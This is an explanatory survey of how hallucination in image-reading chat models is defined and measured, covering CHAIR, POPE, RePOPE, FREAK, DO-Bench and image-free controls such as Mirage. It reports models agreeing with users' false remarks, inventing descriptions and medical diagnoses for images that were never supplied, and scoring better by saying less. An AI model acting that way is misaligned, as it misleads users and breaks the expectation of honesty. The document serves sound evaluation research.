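# Measuring hallucination in multimodal chat models and the limits of model-based factuality judging

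## What counts as a hallucination and what a test of it consists of

A multimodal chat model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. The user supplies a photograph, chart or scanned page with a question or instruction, and the model replies in text. Researchers also call these models multimodal large language models or vision-language models. People use them mostly to answer questions about a picture, describe it, or extract information from a document.

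A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material supplied to the model. A reply that declines to answer or admits to not knowing is an *abstention* and asserts nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces where it could have admitted uncertainty. For models that read images, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of hallucination as text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image. Early studies counted only objects that a caption mentioned but the image lacked. Later ones added attributes such as colour, then relations between objects, and some now count any inaccuracy.

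### Factuality and grounding

"Inaccurate or inconsistent with the image" combines two standards, and a statement can meet one without meeting the other. *Factuality* means that a statement is true of the world. *Grounding* means that the image or document the user supplied supports the statement, whether or not it is true. Many papers call grounding *faithfulness*. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts image errors this way. Describing the apples in a picture as peaches is a faithfulness error, and mistaking the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids is a factuality error. The second example is less clear-cut, since the model has also got wrong what the picture shows.

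A clearer example comes from text. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a news report about a woman arrested after an incident in Belfast and a correct summary of it, then adds a few words to the summary. One version calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but absent from the report. Another calls it "a city in America", which is both false and absent from the report. The first version passes a factuality check, but both fail a grounding check.

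A true statement can also contradict its source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town. The user asks where the 2024 games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The games did take place there, but the answer is wrong because the user asked what the document says.

### One question, three ways to get it wrong

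Errors also differ in where they arise. Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of the Eiffel Tower with the date 1989 printed in the corner and asks how many years earlier the tower was completed. Builders finished the tower in 1889, so the answer is 100. A model that misreads the printed date as 1969 answers 80, which is an error of perception. A model that reads the date correctly but puts the completion in 1899 answers 90, which is an error of knowledge. A model that gets both dates right but subtracts incorrectly might answer 110, which is an error of reasoning.

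A model can make two errors that cancel out. If it misreads one date as 1999 and misremembers another as 1899, it still gets the correct difference of 100, and a test that checks only the final number gives it full marks. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed *MM-THEBench* around this problem. They broke each question into the steps that a correct solution needs, labelled every step as knowledge, perception or reasoning, and checked the model's written working against them. Perception figured in about 50% of the steps, reasoning in 60% and knowledge in 15%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some steps have more than one label. Recognising the Eiffel Tower, for example, takes both perception and knowledge.

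Other schemes classify errors differently. *MMErroR* (2026) adds a fourth kind, misunderstanding the question. *HalluScope* (2026), which borrows its twelve types from an earlier benchmark, MHALO, counts knowledge errors as reasoning errors. The share of reasoning errors in one benchmark is therefore not comparable with the share in another. Labels also cannot separate perception errors from reasoning errors without an experimental control, such as running the question with the image removed.

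### Where the definitions disagree

The oldest dispute is over whether statements that are true but unsupported count as hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces its history. In machine translation, the word meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation, it came to cover any passage that the document did not support, even a true one, so a summary that correctly added "a city of the United Kingdom" would count. Once chat models began to answer questions without a source document, people increasingly used the word for false statements. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) notes that true additions are often helpful and that recent work reserves the term for false or unverifiable statements.

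*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the model's training data supports it, on the ground that the model reached the truth by a faulty route. Bang and colleagues also judge answers against the training data, but they do not count an outdated answer as a hallucination if it matches that data. Their example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. The distinction makes sense, since newer information would fix that answer but would do little for a model that makes things up. However, testers usually cannot inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues assume that it included Wikipedia, and for material it did not include, they ask about things that do not exist. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses one dataset to test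 for contradictions of the supplied text and three separate tasks to test for departures from the training data.

Liu and colleagues try to resolve this disagreement. Suppose the supplied text puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher in summarisation might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not, and each is right by their own reference. Liu and colleagues therefore ask the tester to state what counts as true, how much of that the model can see, which source takes precedence when two conflict, and which claims the test will judge. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Unknown claims do not count, so the true remark about Belfast is not a hallucination unless the tester declares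 the news report complete, which makes anything missing from it false. Researchers can still disagree about which reference to use, but the definition requires the tester to state that choice, which seems to be about as much as a definition can do.

Researchers also disagree about whether an omission counts as a hallucination when the model says nothing false, as when a caption of a photograph of a person holding a spoon never mentions the spoon. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats "omission hallucination" as separate from fabrication. In its example, the model is asked whether such a photograph contains a spoon and answers no, which is false and so counts as a hallucination under any definition. Counting omissions and fabrications separately seems better, because a correction technique that Si and colleagues tested on one model reduced omissions but increased fabrications,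 and a single combined figure could have hidden the increase.

*HalluScope* and Huang and colleagues count wrong reasoning as hallucination, whereas Liu and colleagues exclude errors of planning. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a web-browsing model that reads the page correctly but clicks an unwise button has made a planning error, while a model that reports clicking a button that doesn't exist has hallucinated. The definitions differ less than this suggests, because "110 years" is a false statement however the model reached it. They still disagree about bad plans and about invalid steps that happen to lead to a true conclusion, but most tests don't check the steps.

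### The five parts of a test

Every test of hallucination has the same five parts, whether or not its designers spell them out. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark suite whose image portion, FACTS Multimodal, illustrates all five.

| Part | What it fixes | In FACTS Multimodal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The images and questions that models face | About 1,500 questions about images |
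| Reference | The standard for a right answer | A rubric (a list of facts that people wrote for each question), plus common knowledge and the image |
| Unit | The thing that counts as one item | The whole answer |
| Formula | The step from counts to a score | Share of answers that cover the essential facts and contradict nothing |
| Scorer | Whoever or whatever decides | A language model |

Changing any row changes the score even if the model stays the same. The prompts are the easiest row to overlook. OpenAI drew the test in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and it warns that these do not represent ordinary traffic. The resulting rate describes behaviour on cases picked for their difficulty.

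The choice of unit matters more, because two sensible choices can give very different numbers. Testers may count whole answers, single claims (checkable statements taken from a longer answer), objects named in a caption, or spans (stretches of text that an annotator marks as wrong). Suppose a model describes a photograph of a kitchen in ten claims, including that there is a wooden table and that a red kettle stands on the stove. Nine are true, but the kettle is blue. The hallucination rate is 10% if testers count claims and 100% if they count answers, because the only answer contains an error.

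A second model writes only that the picture shows a kitchen with a table. Both claims are true, so it scores 0% on both measures, better than the first model, even though it tells the user far less. A test can guard against this only by also scoring what the answer leaves out, which is why Cheng and colleagues report a Coverage score alongside their No-Contradiction score.

Counting hallucinations by answer makes longer answers look worse, even when each claim is equally likely to be false. If every claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, the expected share of false claims is 10% at any length. But the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is 19% (1 − 0.9²) for two claims and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) for ten.

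Counting errors by claim or by answer can change which model looks worse. In August 2025, OpenAI released a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* with its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the chart, two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, have almost the same share of incorrect claims, 12.7% and 12.9%. But 22.0% of o3's responses had at least one major error, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's. The o3 model also made more correct claims per response, 7.7 against 6.8. These figures imply that an average o3 response had roughly nine claims, about one of them wrong, yet fewer than a quarter of o3's responses had a major error. Either the errors are concentrated in a few responses or most of them are minor, and the chart does not show which.

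### The scorer, and how to score it

A few lines of code can score a multiple-choice question. Free text is harder to score because a right answer can be worded in many ways. For example, "1949", "the year before 1950" and "four years after the war ended" all give the same date. Simple word matching can also find a match where there is none. Chen, Yang and colleagues had to filter out "orange" because their word-matching scorer kept counting it as a fruit when the caption meant the colour. People handle such cases easily, but they are slow and expensive. Huang and colleagues judged it impractical at scale to mark written reasoning step by step by hand, which often ran to thousands of tokens (word fragments). So testers turned to a *judge*, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is correct or supported.

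Judges also make mistakes, which testers measure using items that people have already labelled. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained safety violations. The same arithmetic applies to hallucinations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, flagged (true positives, TP) | 63 | 47 |
| Faulty, missed (false negatives, FN) | 20 | 36 |
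| Sound, flagged (false positives, FP) | 133 | 69 |
| Sound, passed (true negatives, TN) | 784 | 848 |
| Precision = TP / (TP + FP) | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Recall = TP / (TP + FN) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

*Precision* is the share of a judge's flags that are correct. *Recall* is the share of real errors it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of sound items it wrongly flags. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). For judge A, F1 on the faulty items is 126/279, or 0.45. With sound items as the class to find, its F1 is 0.91. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two, 0.68, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left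 unflagged, which for judge A is (0.76 + 0.85) / 2. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

Judge B has the higher macro-F1, but judge A has the higher balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues favour balanced accuracy for comparing models because it does not depend on how common errors are in the labelled set. If the same judge A were tested on a set in which half the items are faulty, its precision would rise from 0.32 to about 0.84 and its macro-F1 from 0.68 to 0.81, while its balanced accuracy would stay the same. Someone who has to read every flagged answer by hand may reasonably want judge B, since about two-thirds of judge A's flags are false alarms.

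Precision and recall also depend on which class the tester calls positive. Cheng and colleagues make "no contradiction" the positive class, and their judge's precision is 90.7% on that class but 63.4% on contradictions.

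## Checking named objects and details against a labelled image

Some tests of image hallucination need no judge because people have already listed what each photograph contains, and a short program can compare the model's words with that list. Most of these tests use MSCOCO (usually called COCO), a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object, such as people, benches and hot dogs.

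### CHAIR: counting false objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced one of the first such tests, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has four steps:

1. A model writes a caption for a photograph.
2. A program splits the caption into words and makes each one singular.
3. A list of synonyms maps the words to COCO's 80 objects, so "player" counts as "person". The program keeps two-word names together, so "hot dog" does not also count as "dog".
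4. The program checks each object against the photograph's labels. An object counts as present if annotators outlined it or if a person mentioned it in one of the captions that come with the dataset.

The last step uses two lists because each has gaps. Annotators outlined only dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, which would then look like a false object. People writing captions leave out many visible things. Using either list alone, Rohrbach and colleagues got hallucination rates that were too high.

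CHAIR gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

CHAIR_i = false objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences with at least one false object ÷ all sentences

One model in the 2018 study wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph without a bench. The program finds a person, a cell phone and a bench in the caption. One of the three objects is false, so CHAIR_i is 33%, and the only sentence contains a false object, so CHAIR_s is 100%. A second model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0% on both. If these two captions were the whole test, CHAIR_i would be 20% (one object in five) and CHAIR_s would be 50% (one sentence in two). The caption with the bench scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, with 0.87 against 0.54.

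### Why CHAIR scores from different papers don't compare

The captions in 2018 averaged nine words, so nearly every caption was a single sentence, but chat models write paragraphs. If a five-sentence description contains one false object, CHAIR_s is 20% when testers count sentences and 100% when they count captions.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) rewrote the CHAIR formula to count captions. But four later papers that use CHAIR to test training or correction methods are inconsistent about the unit, sometimes within the same paper. They are *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025), *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), *When Looking Is Not Enough* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh,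 2026).

| | Unit of CHAIR_s | Longest caption allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* | Sentences | 512 tokens |
| *Not Blind but Silenced* | Captions, under the name "sentence-level" | 512 tokens |
| Cao and colleagues | Captions in the text, sentences in the formula | 1,024 tokens |
| Jana and colleagues | Captions | 140 tokens |

The code may not match the printed formula either. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many of these papers test, has a CHAIR_s of 50.0% in Cao and colleagues' paper and 47.8% in Jana and colleagues'. Because the figures are close, Cao and colleagues probably counted captions too.

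Caption length matters at least as much as the unit. Li and colleagues gave five models two instructions that mean nearly the same thing, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image". With the second, mPLUG-Owl's captions nearly tripled in average length and its CHAIR_s rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words with either instruction, and its CHAIR_s stayed below 4%. The order of the models also changed, with LLaVA's CHAIR_i slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's for the first instruction (10.5% against 11.1%) and slightly higher for the second (18.8% against 18.2%).

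Cao and colleagues report a CHAIR_s of 6.8% for Qwen-VL-Chat, while Jana and colleagues report 46.6%. Both used COCO photographs and asked for a detailed description in almost the same words. The token limits can't explain the gap, because the paper with the higher limit got the shorter captions, less than a fifth as long as LLaVA-1.5's. Those captions mentioned 53% of the objects in the photographs, compared with 76% in the other paper. It isn't clear why the model's captions were so short in one set-up, but a reader who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the model had improved greatly.

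A model can therefore lower its CHAIR score by saying less. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *THRONE* that, in the extreme case, a model that names one object correctly and answers "A natural scene" for every other photograph gets a perfect score. To address this, Jana and colleagues report recall, here the share of the photograph's objects that the caption mentions, and accept a lower CHAIR_s only if recall stays about the same.

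The word matching also makes mistakes. Kaul and colleagues found that CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a chair. When a model wrote that a fruit display was appealing to customers, CHAIR counted "customers" as a hallucinated person, although the sentence doesn't say that anyone is in the picture. Such phrases are rare in short captions but common in long descriptions. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, November 2026) still reports CHAIR_s as a main result, with scores from 8.33% to 44.33% across the correction methods it compares.

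### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed a different test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), so that scores would not depend on caption length or word matching. The tester asks questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" and the model answers yes or no. The standard version uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects in the photograph and three about objects that are absent.

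It comes in three variants, which differ only in how the tester picks the absent objects:

- **Random:** any objects that are not in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the objects that appear most often in the whole dataset but not in this photograph.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a computer mouse.

The popular and adversarial variants follow from what Li and colleagues saw in captions. For the four models they examined, about half of the false objects were among the ten most common objects in COCO. InstructBLIP's accuracy fell in the expected order, from 88.7% on the random variant to 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. Nearly all of the drop came from questions about absent objects, since the questions about present objects are the same in all three.

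POPE's main score is F1 with "yes" as the positive class, which is an odd choice for a test of hallucination. Each variant has 1,500 questions about present objects and 1,500 about absent ones. A model that answers yes to all of them has 1,500 true positives, 1,500 false positives and no false negatives. Its accuracy is 50%, but its F1 is 2 × 1,500 / (2 × 1,500 + 1,500), or 67%, which looks mediocre instead of worthless. A model that always answers no also has 50% accuracy, but its F1 is 0.

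MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial variants and still had an F1 of 66.67%. F1 also barely separates a usable model from a broken one. On the adversarial variant, LLaVA, which said yes 99% of the time, was only 4.4 points below MiniGPT-4 on F1 (67.0% against 71.4%) but 15.8 points below it on accuracy (50.8% against 66.6%). Accuracy is the better single number here because the two kinds of question are equally common, and the share of yes answers should appear next to it.

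The same bias weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues worded the question four ways and found that LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.78 points, whereas four captioning instructions varied its CHAIR_i by 3.22. But the four F1 scores ran from 66.67% to 68.65%, barely above what a model would score by always answering yes. A model that says yes to almost every picture will keep doing so when the question is reworded. Yes-or-no questions probably are more stable than caption requests, but LLaVA's scores are weak evidence for this.

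### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs and agree on an answer to each question. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% were mislabelled and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "no".

The wrong yes labels came mostly from annotators mistaking one object for another that looks similar, such as a scooter for a motorcycle, or a mouse and keyboard for a laptop. The wrong no labels came from objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers and dropped the ambiguous questions. According to *SpecLook* (2026), this leaves 2,774 of the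 3,000 questions in the random variant, 2,727 in the popular variant and 2,684 in the adversarial variant.

Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking. The table shows five of the 17 open-weight models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, with scores averaged over the three variants.

| Model | Share of yes answers, old labels | F1 and rank, old labels | F1 and rank, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
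| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9% (3rd) | 94.2% (1st) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The models that fell after the relabelling answered yes most often. If a scooter is wrongly labelled "motorcycle", the scoring counts a hallucinated yes as a hit and a correct no as a miss. InternVL2.5-78B had 254 misses under the old labels and about 78 under the new ones. InternVL2.5-26B, which led under the old labels, answered yes for 1,402 of the 1,500 objects labelled as present. Since about 140 of those objects were absent, at least 40 of its hits must have been hallucinations.

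Label errors also limit the accuracy a model can score. On the random variant, a model that answered every question correctly would disagree with 9.3% of the yes labels and 0.3% of the no labels, so its accuracy could not exceed about 95%, even if every ambiguous question were marked in its favour. InternVL2.5-26B already scored 94.7% there. Near this limit, most apparent errors may be label errors. For example, the system in *SpecLook* answers easy questions after a single look at the image, and POPE marked 234 of those answers wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of them were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and only 56 were real errors.

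POPE's random variant is therefore saturated for the open-weight models of 2024 and early 2025, meaning that a higher score would no longer indicate fewer hallucinations. The adversarial variant was less saturated under the old labels, where the best of the 17 models reached 88.6% accuracy. Correcting the labels makes the ranking more trustworthy but doesn't make the questions harder. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models get more than 90% of both kinds of question right, and recommend adding a benchmark with harder absent objects.

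Older models still have room to improve on POPE. In Cao and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 79.8% accuracy and InstructBLIP 76.3%. This is one reason papers on correction methods, which often start from those two models, still use the test. Such a paper can show a real gain on POPE that is only weak evidence about newer models.

### Do yes-or-no scores predict errors in descriptions?

Users are more likely to ask for a description than to go through a list of objects, so POPE is useful mainly if its scores carry over to descriptions. Li and colleagues argued that they do, after comparing each model's yes-or-no answers with its own captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered no, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of 1,445. Nearly all the objects in the captions had received a yes.

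Kaul and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion a year later. They asked models to describe each photograph in detail, then gave the description, without the photograph, to a language model and asked it, for every object category, whether the description implied that such an object was present. To reduce mistakes, they used several language models and several wordings of the question, and discarded cases where the answers differed. When checked against human readers' judgements, this method made about half as many mistakes as CHAIR.

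Models that made fewer errors on yes-or-no questions did not make fewer in descriptions, and the two error rates were often anti-correlated. When asked about a photograph of bananas in a shop, one model correctly answered that there were no apples or oranges, but its description of the picture placed apples on the left and oranges on the right. LLaVA-1.5 described a street scene without mentioning a traffic light, but wrongly answered that there was one when asked.

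These findings conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues checked whether a model's answers about an object match its captions, while Kaul and colleagues checked whether a model that does well on one test does well on the other. Short captions make the first check easy to pass. InstructBLIP's were about eight words long, which leaves little room to mention an object after answering that it was absent. The check also leaves out the traffic-light case, where the model answers yes about an absent object that its caption never mentions. Kaul and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to long descriptions, but it comes from 2023 and 2024 models, and the relationship may differ in current ones. Anyone who cares about descriptions would be safer testing them directly.

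Kaul and colleagues also point out that POPE's three absent objects per photograph are a small sample. COCO has 80 kinds of object, so a typical photograph lacks more than 70 of them. When they asked about all of them, they found far more hallucinations than with the standard POPE questions.

### FREAK: pictures that defy common sense

Another weakness of ordinary photographs is that a model can often guess what is in them. For example, a kitchen usually has a sink. For *FREAK*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) made pictures in which the obvious guess is wrong. They also describe POPE and AMBER, another older benchmark, as nearly saturated for current models. That seems too strong as a general claim about AMBER, because most of the correction methods Cui and colleagues compared scored between 78% and 86% on it.

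For each FREAK picture, a language model proposes an object, a normal detail and an abnormal one, such as a traffic light with red at the bottom instead of the top. An image generator draws the normal version, and an editing model changes the one detail. This works better than asking for the abnormal picture directly, because image generators tend to produce the normal version anyway. People checked every picture and question. FREAK contains 1,786 realistic images and 1,799 questions about counts, positions, text, shapes and other details.

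A thousand of the questions are multiple choice, with four options: the correct answer, the common-sense answer, another wrong answer, and a statement that the correct answer is not listed. The other 799 are open-ended, and a language model sorts the replies into correct answers, common-sense errors and other errors. Yin and colleagues report accuracy and a "hallucination rate", the share of replies that give the common-sense answer.

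| | Accuracy | Common-sense answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.7% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| o3 | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 29.9% | 55.6% |

The human participants were 100 undergraduates, who each answered about 18 questions after being warned that the pictures might be counter-intuitive. Counting was the hardest task for every model, and none reached 25% on it, although more than 90% of the counting questions involve fewer than six things. These models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

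The hallucination rate counts only the errors that come from expectation, so accuracy is the better guide to the total number of errors. If a traffic light has red at the bottom, answering "middle" and answering "top" are both wrong, but only "top" raises the rate, because that is where red normally is. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to about 86%, and the remaining 14% of its replies were wrong in some other way.

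Yin and colleagues also ran some of the multiple-choice questions on the unedited pictures. InternVL3-38B scored 93.6% on these and 44.0% on the edited ones, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 90.3% to 36.3%. So the questions themselves are not confusing. But the high scores on unedited pictures don't show that the models used the relevant detail, since a model that ignored the picture and relied on common sense would also do well. The edits did have some effect. Even on questions the models got wrong, switching to the edited picture made the common-sense answer less likely, and the correct answer gained more probability than the other two options, but not enough for the models to choose it.

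More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. The o3 model scored 43.0% at high reasoning effort and 45.2% at low effort. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about two points from reasoning, but most of the models tested lost accuracy.

### DO-Bench: separating weak sight from suggestibility

A wrong answer on POPE or FREAK doesn't reveal its cause. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate two causes by changing one thing at a time. They generated 124 scenes, each with an out-of-place object, and removed an object that one would expect to find there. Each scene has ten yes-or-no questions, 1,240 in total.

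Eight of the ten questions use the full picture and vary only the prompt. Each of the two objects has one neutral prompt, followed by three that begin with a false remark from the user, worded with increasing confidence. For the object that is in the image, the remarks say that it is not, starting with "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain". The last two questions use a neutral prompt and a cropped picture, which shows first that object with its surroundings and then the object alone.

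Wang and colleagues calculate two scores out of 100 from the answers:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − average percentage of present objects missed in the two cropped views

PriorRobust = 100 × (1 − ½ (A + B))

A measures how often the model denies that the present object is in the image across the four prompts, and B measures how often it affirms that the absent object is there. Each is the area under the curve of error rates, divided by the largest possible area. For example, if a model denies the present object 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time as the remarks grow more confident, the area is 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.75 out of a possible 3, so A is 0.25. If B is 0.05, PriorRobust is 85.

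| | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.2% | 87.9 | 58.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 69.9% | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.7% | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |

A model that always answered yes would score 50 on PriorRobust, because it would get every question about the present object right and every question about the absent one wrong. A model that answered correctly after a neutral prompt but otherwise always agreed with the user would score about 17. So LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP were mostly repeating what the user had told them. The two InternVL2.5 rows show that a larger model was not always harder to mislead.

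PerceptionAbility has the same flaw as POPE's F1. It uses only questions about objects that are present, so a model that always said yes would score 100. InstructBLIP's 89.1, which is higher than GPT-5.2's score, is therefore weak evidence of good perception. Adding crops in which the object is absent would fix this. The sample is also small, with 124 scenes per cropped view, so the four-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 amounts to about five scenes.

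The name PriorRobust is also broader than what the score measures. In research on hallucination, a "prior" usually means what a model expects from its training, such as that a person on the phone will be sitting on a bench. In DO-Bench, it means a false remark by the user. A model might resist such remarks and still report a bench that isn't there. The neutral question about the removed object comes closest to testing such expectations, but it is only one of the four prompts in B.

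## Testing whether the answer came from the image

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. The usual answer may be right, as when a model says that the bananas in a photograph are yellow. The wording of the question may reveal the answer, or the model may have seen the question and its answer during training. On a multiple-choice test, it may guess correctly.

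An *image-free control* tests whether the answers came from the images. The tester runs the same questions with the images removed, then compares the score with both the original score and the score expected from random guessing. If a model gets 50% without the images, the text must contain strong clues when each question has five options, but the score could come from guessing alone when the questions are yes-or-no.

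### Describing images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, began by testing whether models notice that an image is missing. They built a set of 200 questions called Phantom-0, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, licence plates and satellite views. Each question refers to an image, but the model receives only the text. GPT-5 acts as the judge and looks for any mention of the missing image or any sign of doubt:

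mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that mention the missing image or express uncertainty

The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they answered confidently more than 60% of the time. When asked to name the celestial object in a picture, GPT-4.1 said Saturn and mentioned its rings, Gemini 3 Pro said Mars, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said the Moon. Gemini 3 Pro also read out a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342.

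Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations because in a mirage the model invents the whole input instead of a detail. A mirage is still a hallucination in the usual sense, since nothing the user supplied supports it. The formula counts mirages only approximately. It includes any confident reply, even one that gives general information without describing a picture, and it leaves out invented descriptions that contain a hedge.

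### Does the prompt invite the error?

One objection is that the tester misleads the model, which might reasonably assume there is an image if the app indicates that one is attached. Asadi and colleagues ran several conditions that bear on this.

| What the model received | Mirage rate |
|---|---|
| The question alone, through the developer interface (API) | Over 60% on average |
| The question and an instruction to rely on the visual evidence | 90–100% for most models |
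| The question and the line "Number of attachments: 1", through the API | Much higher than for the question alone |
| The question alone, in a consumer app | Lower than through the API |
| The question and the attachments line, in a consumer app | Similar to the API |

The objection explains part of the result, because suggesting that an image exists makes mirages more common. But it doesn't explain the first row, where only the question implied an image. Asadi and colleagues did add "Answer based on the image" to a few questions that would otherwise have been ambiguous. Even so, a reliable model would point out that it had received no image. The 60% figure is therefore evidence of a real failure, but it comes from API requests and probably overstates how often people using the apps would see the failure.

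The objection is stronger against a second experiment, in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose a patient from a missing image. Asadi and colleagues ran a prompt that falsely said one image was attached, 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including brain scans, heart traces and skin photographs. Diagnoses of disease far outnumbered normal findings, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most common. This shows what could happen if an upload failed and the software still reported an attachment, but the experiment didn't measure how often the model would diagnose melanoma without that false statement.

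### How much of a score remains without the images

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six established benchmarks, two of which use video, and kept the prompts the same. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Without the images, the models kept an average of 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. This share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

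These shares make the problem look worse than it is, because they include lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its score (50 / 70), even if the text contained no clues.

Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three models answered correctly without images on three multiple-choice benchmarks, so readers can calculate the accuracy.

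| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
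| MicroVQA (microscopy), GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |

Random guessing would score about 20–25% on these questions, so the models found clues in the text. But the images also helped a lot. Asadi and colleagues' own counts show that, on two benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro gained at least as much accuracy from the images as it had without them, although they write that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain. Of the three models, the one that scored highest with images also lost the most accuracy without them, as one would expect of a model that uses them.

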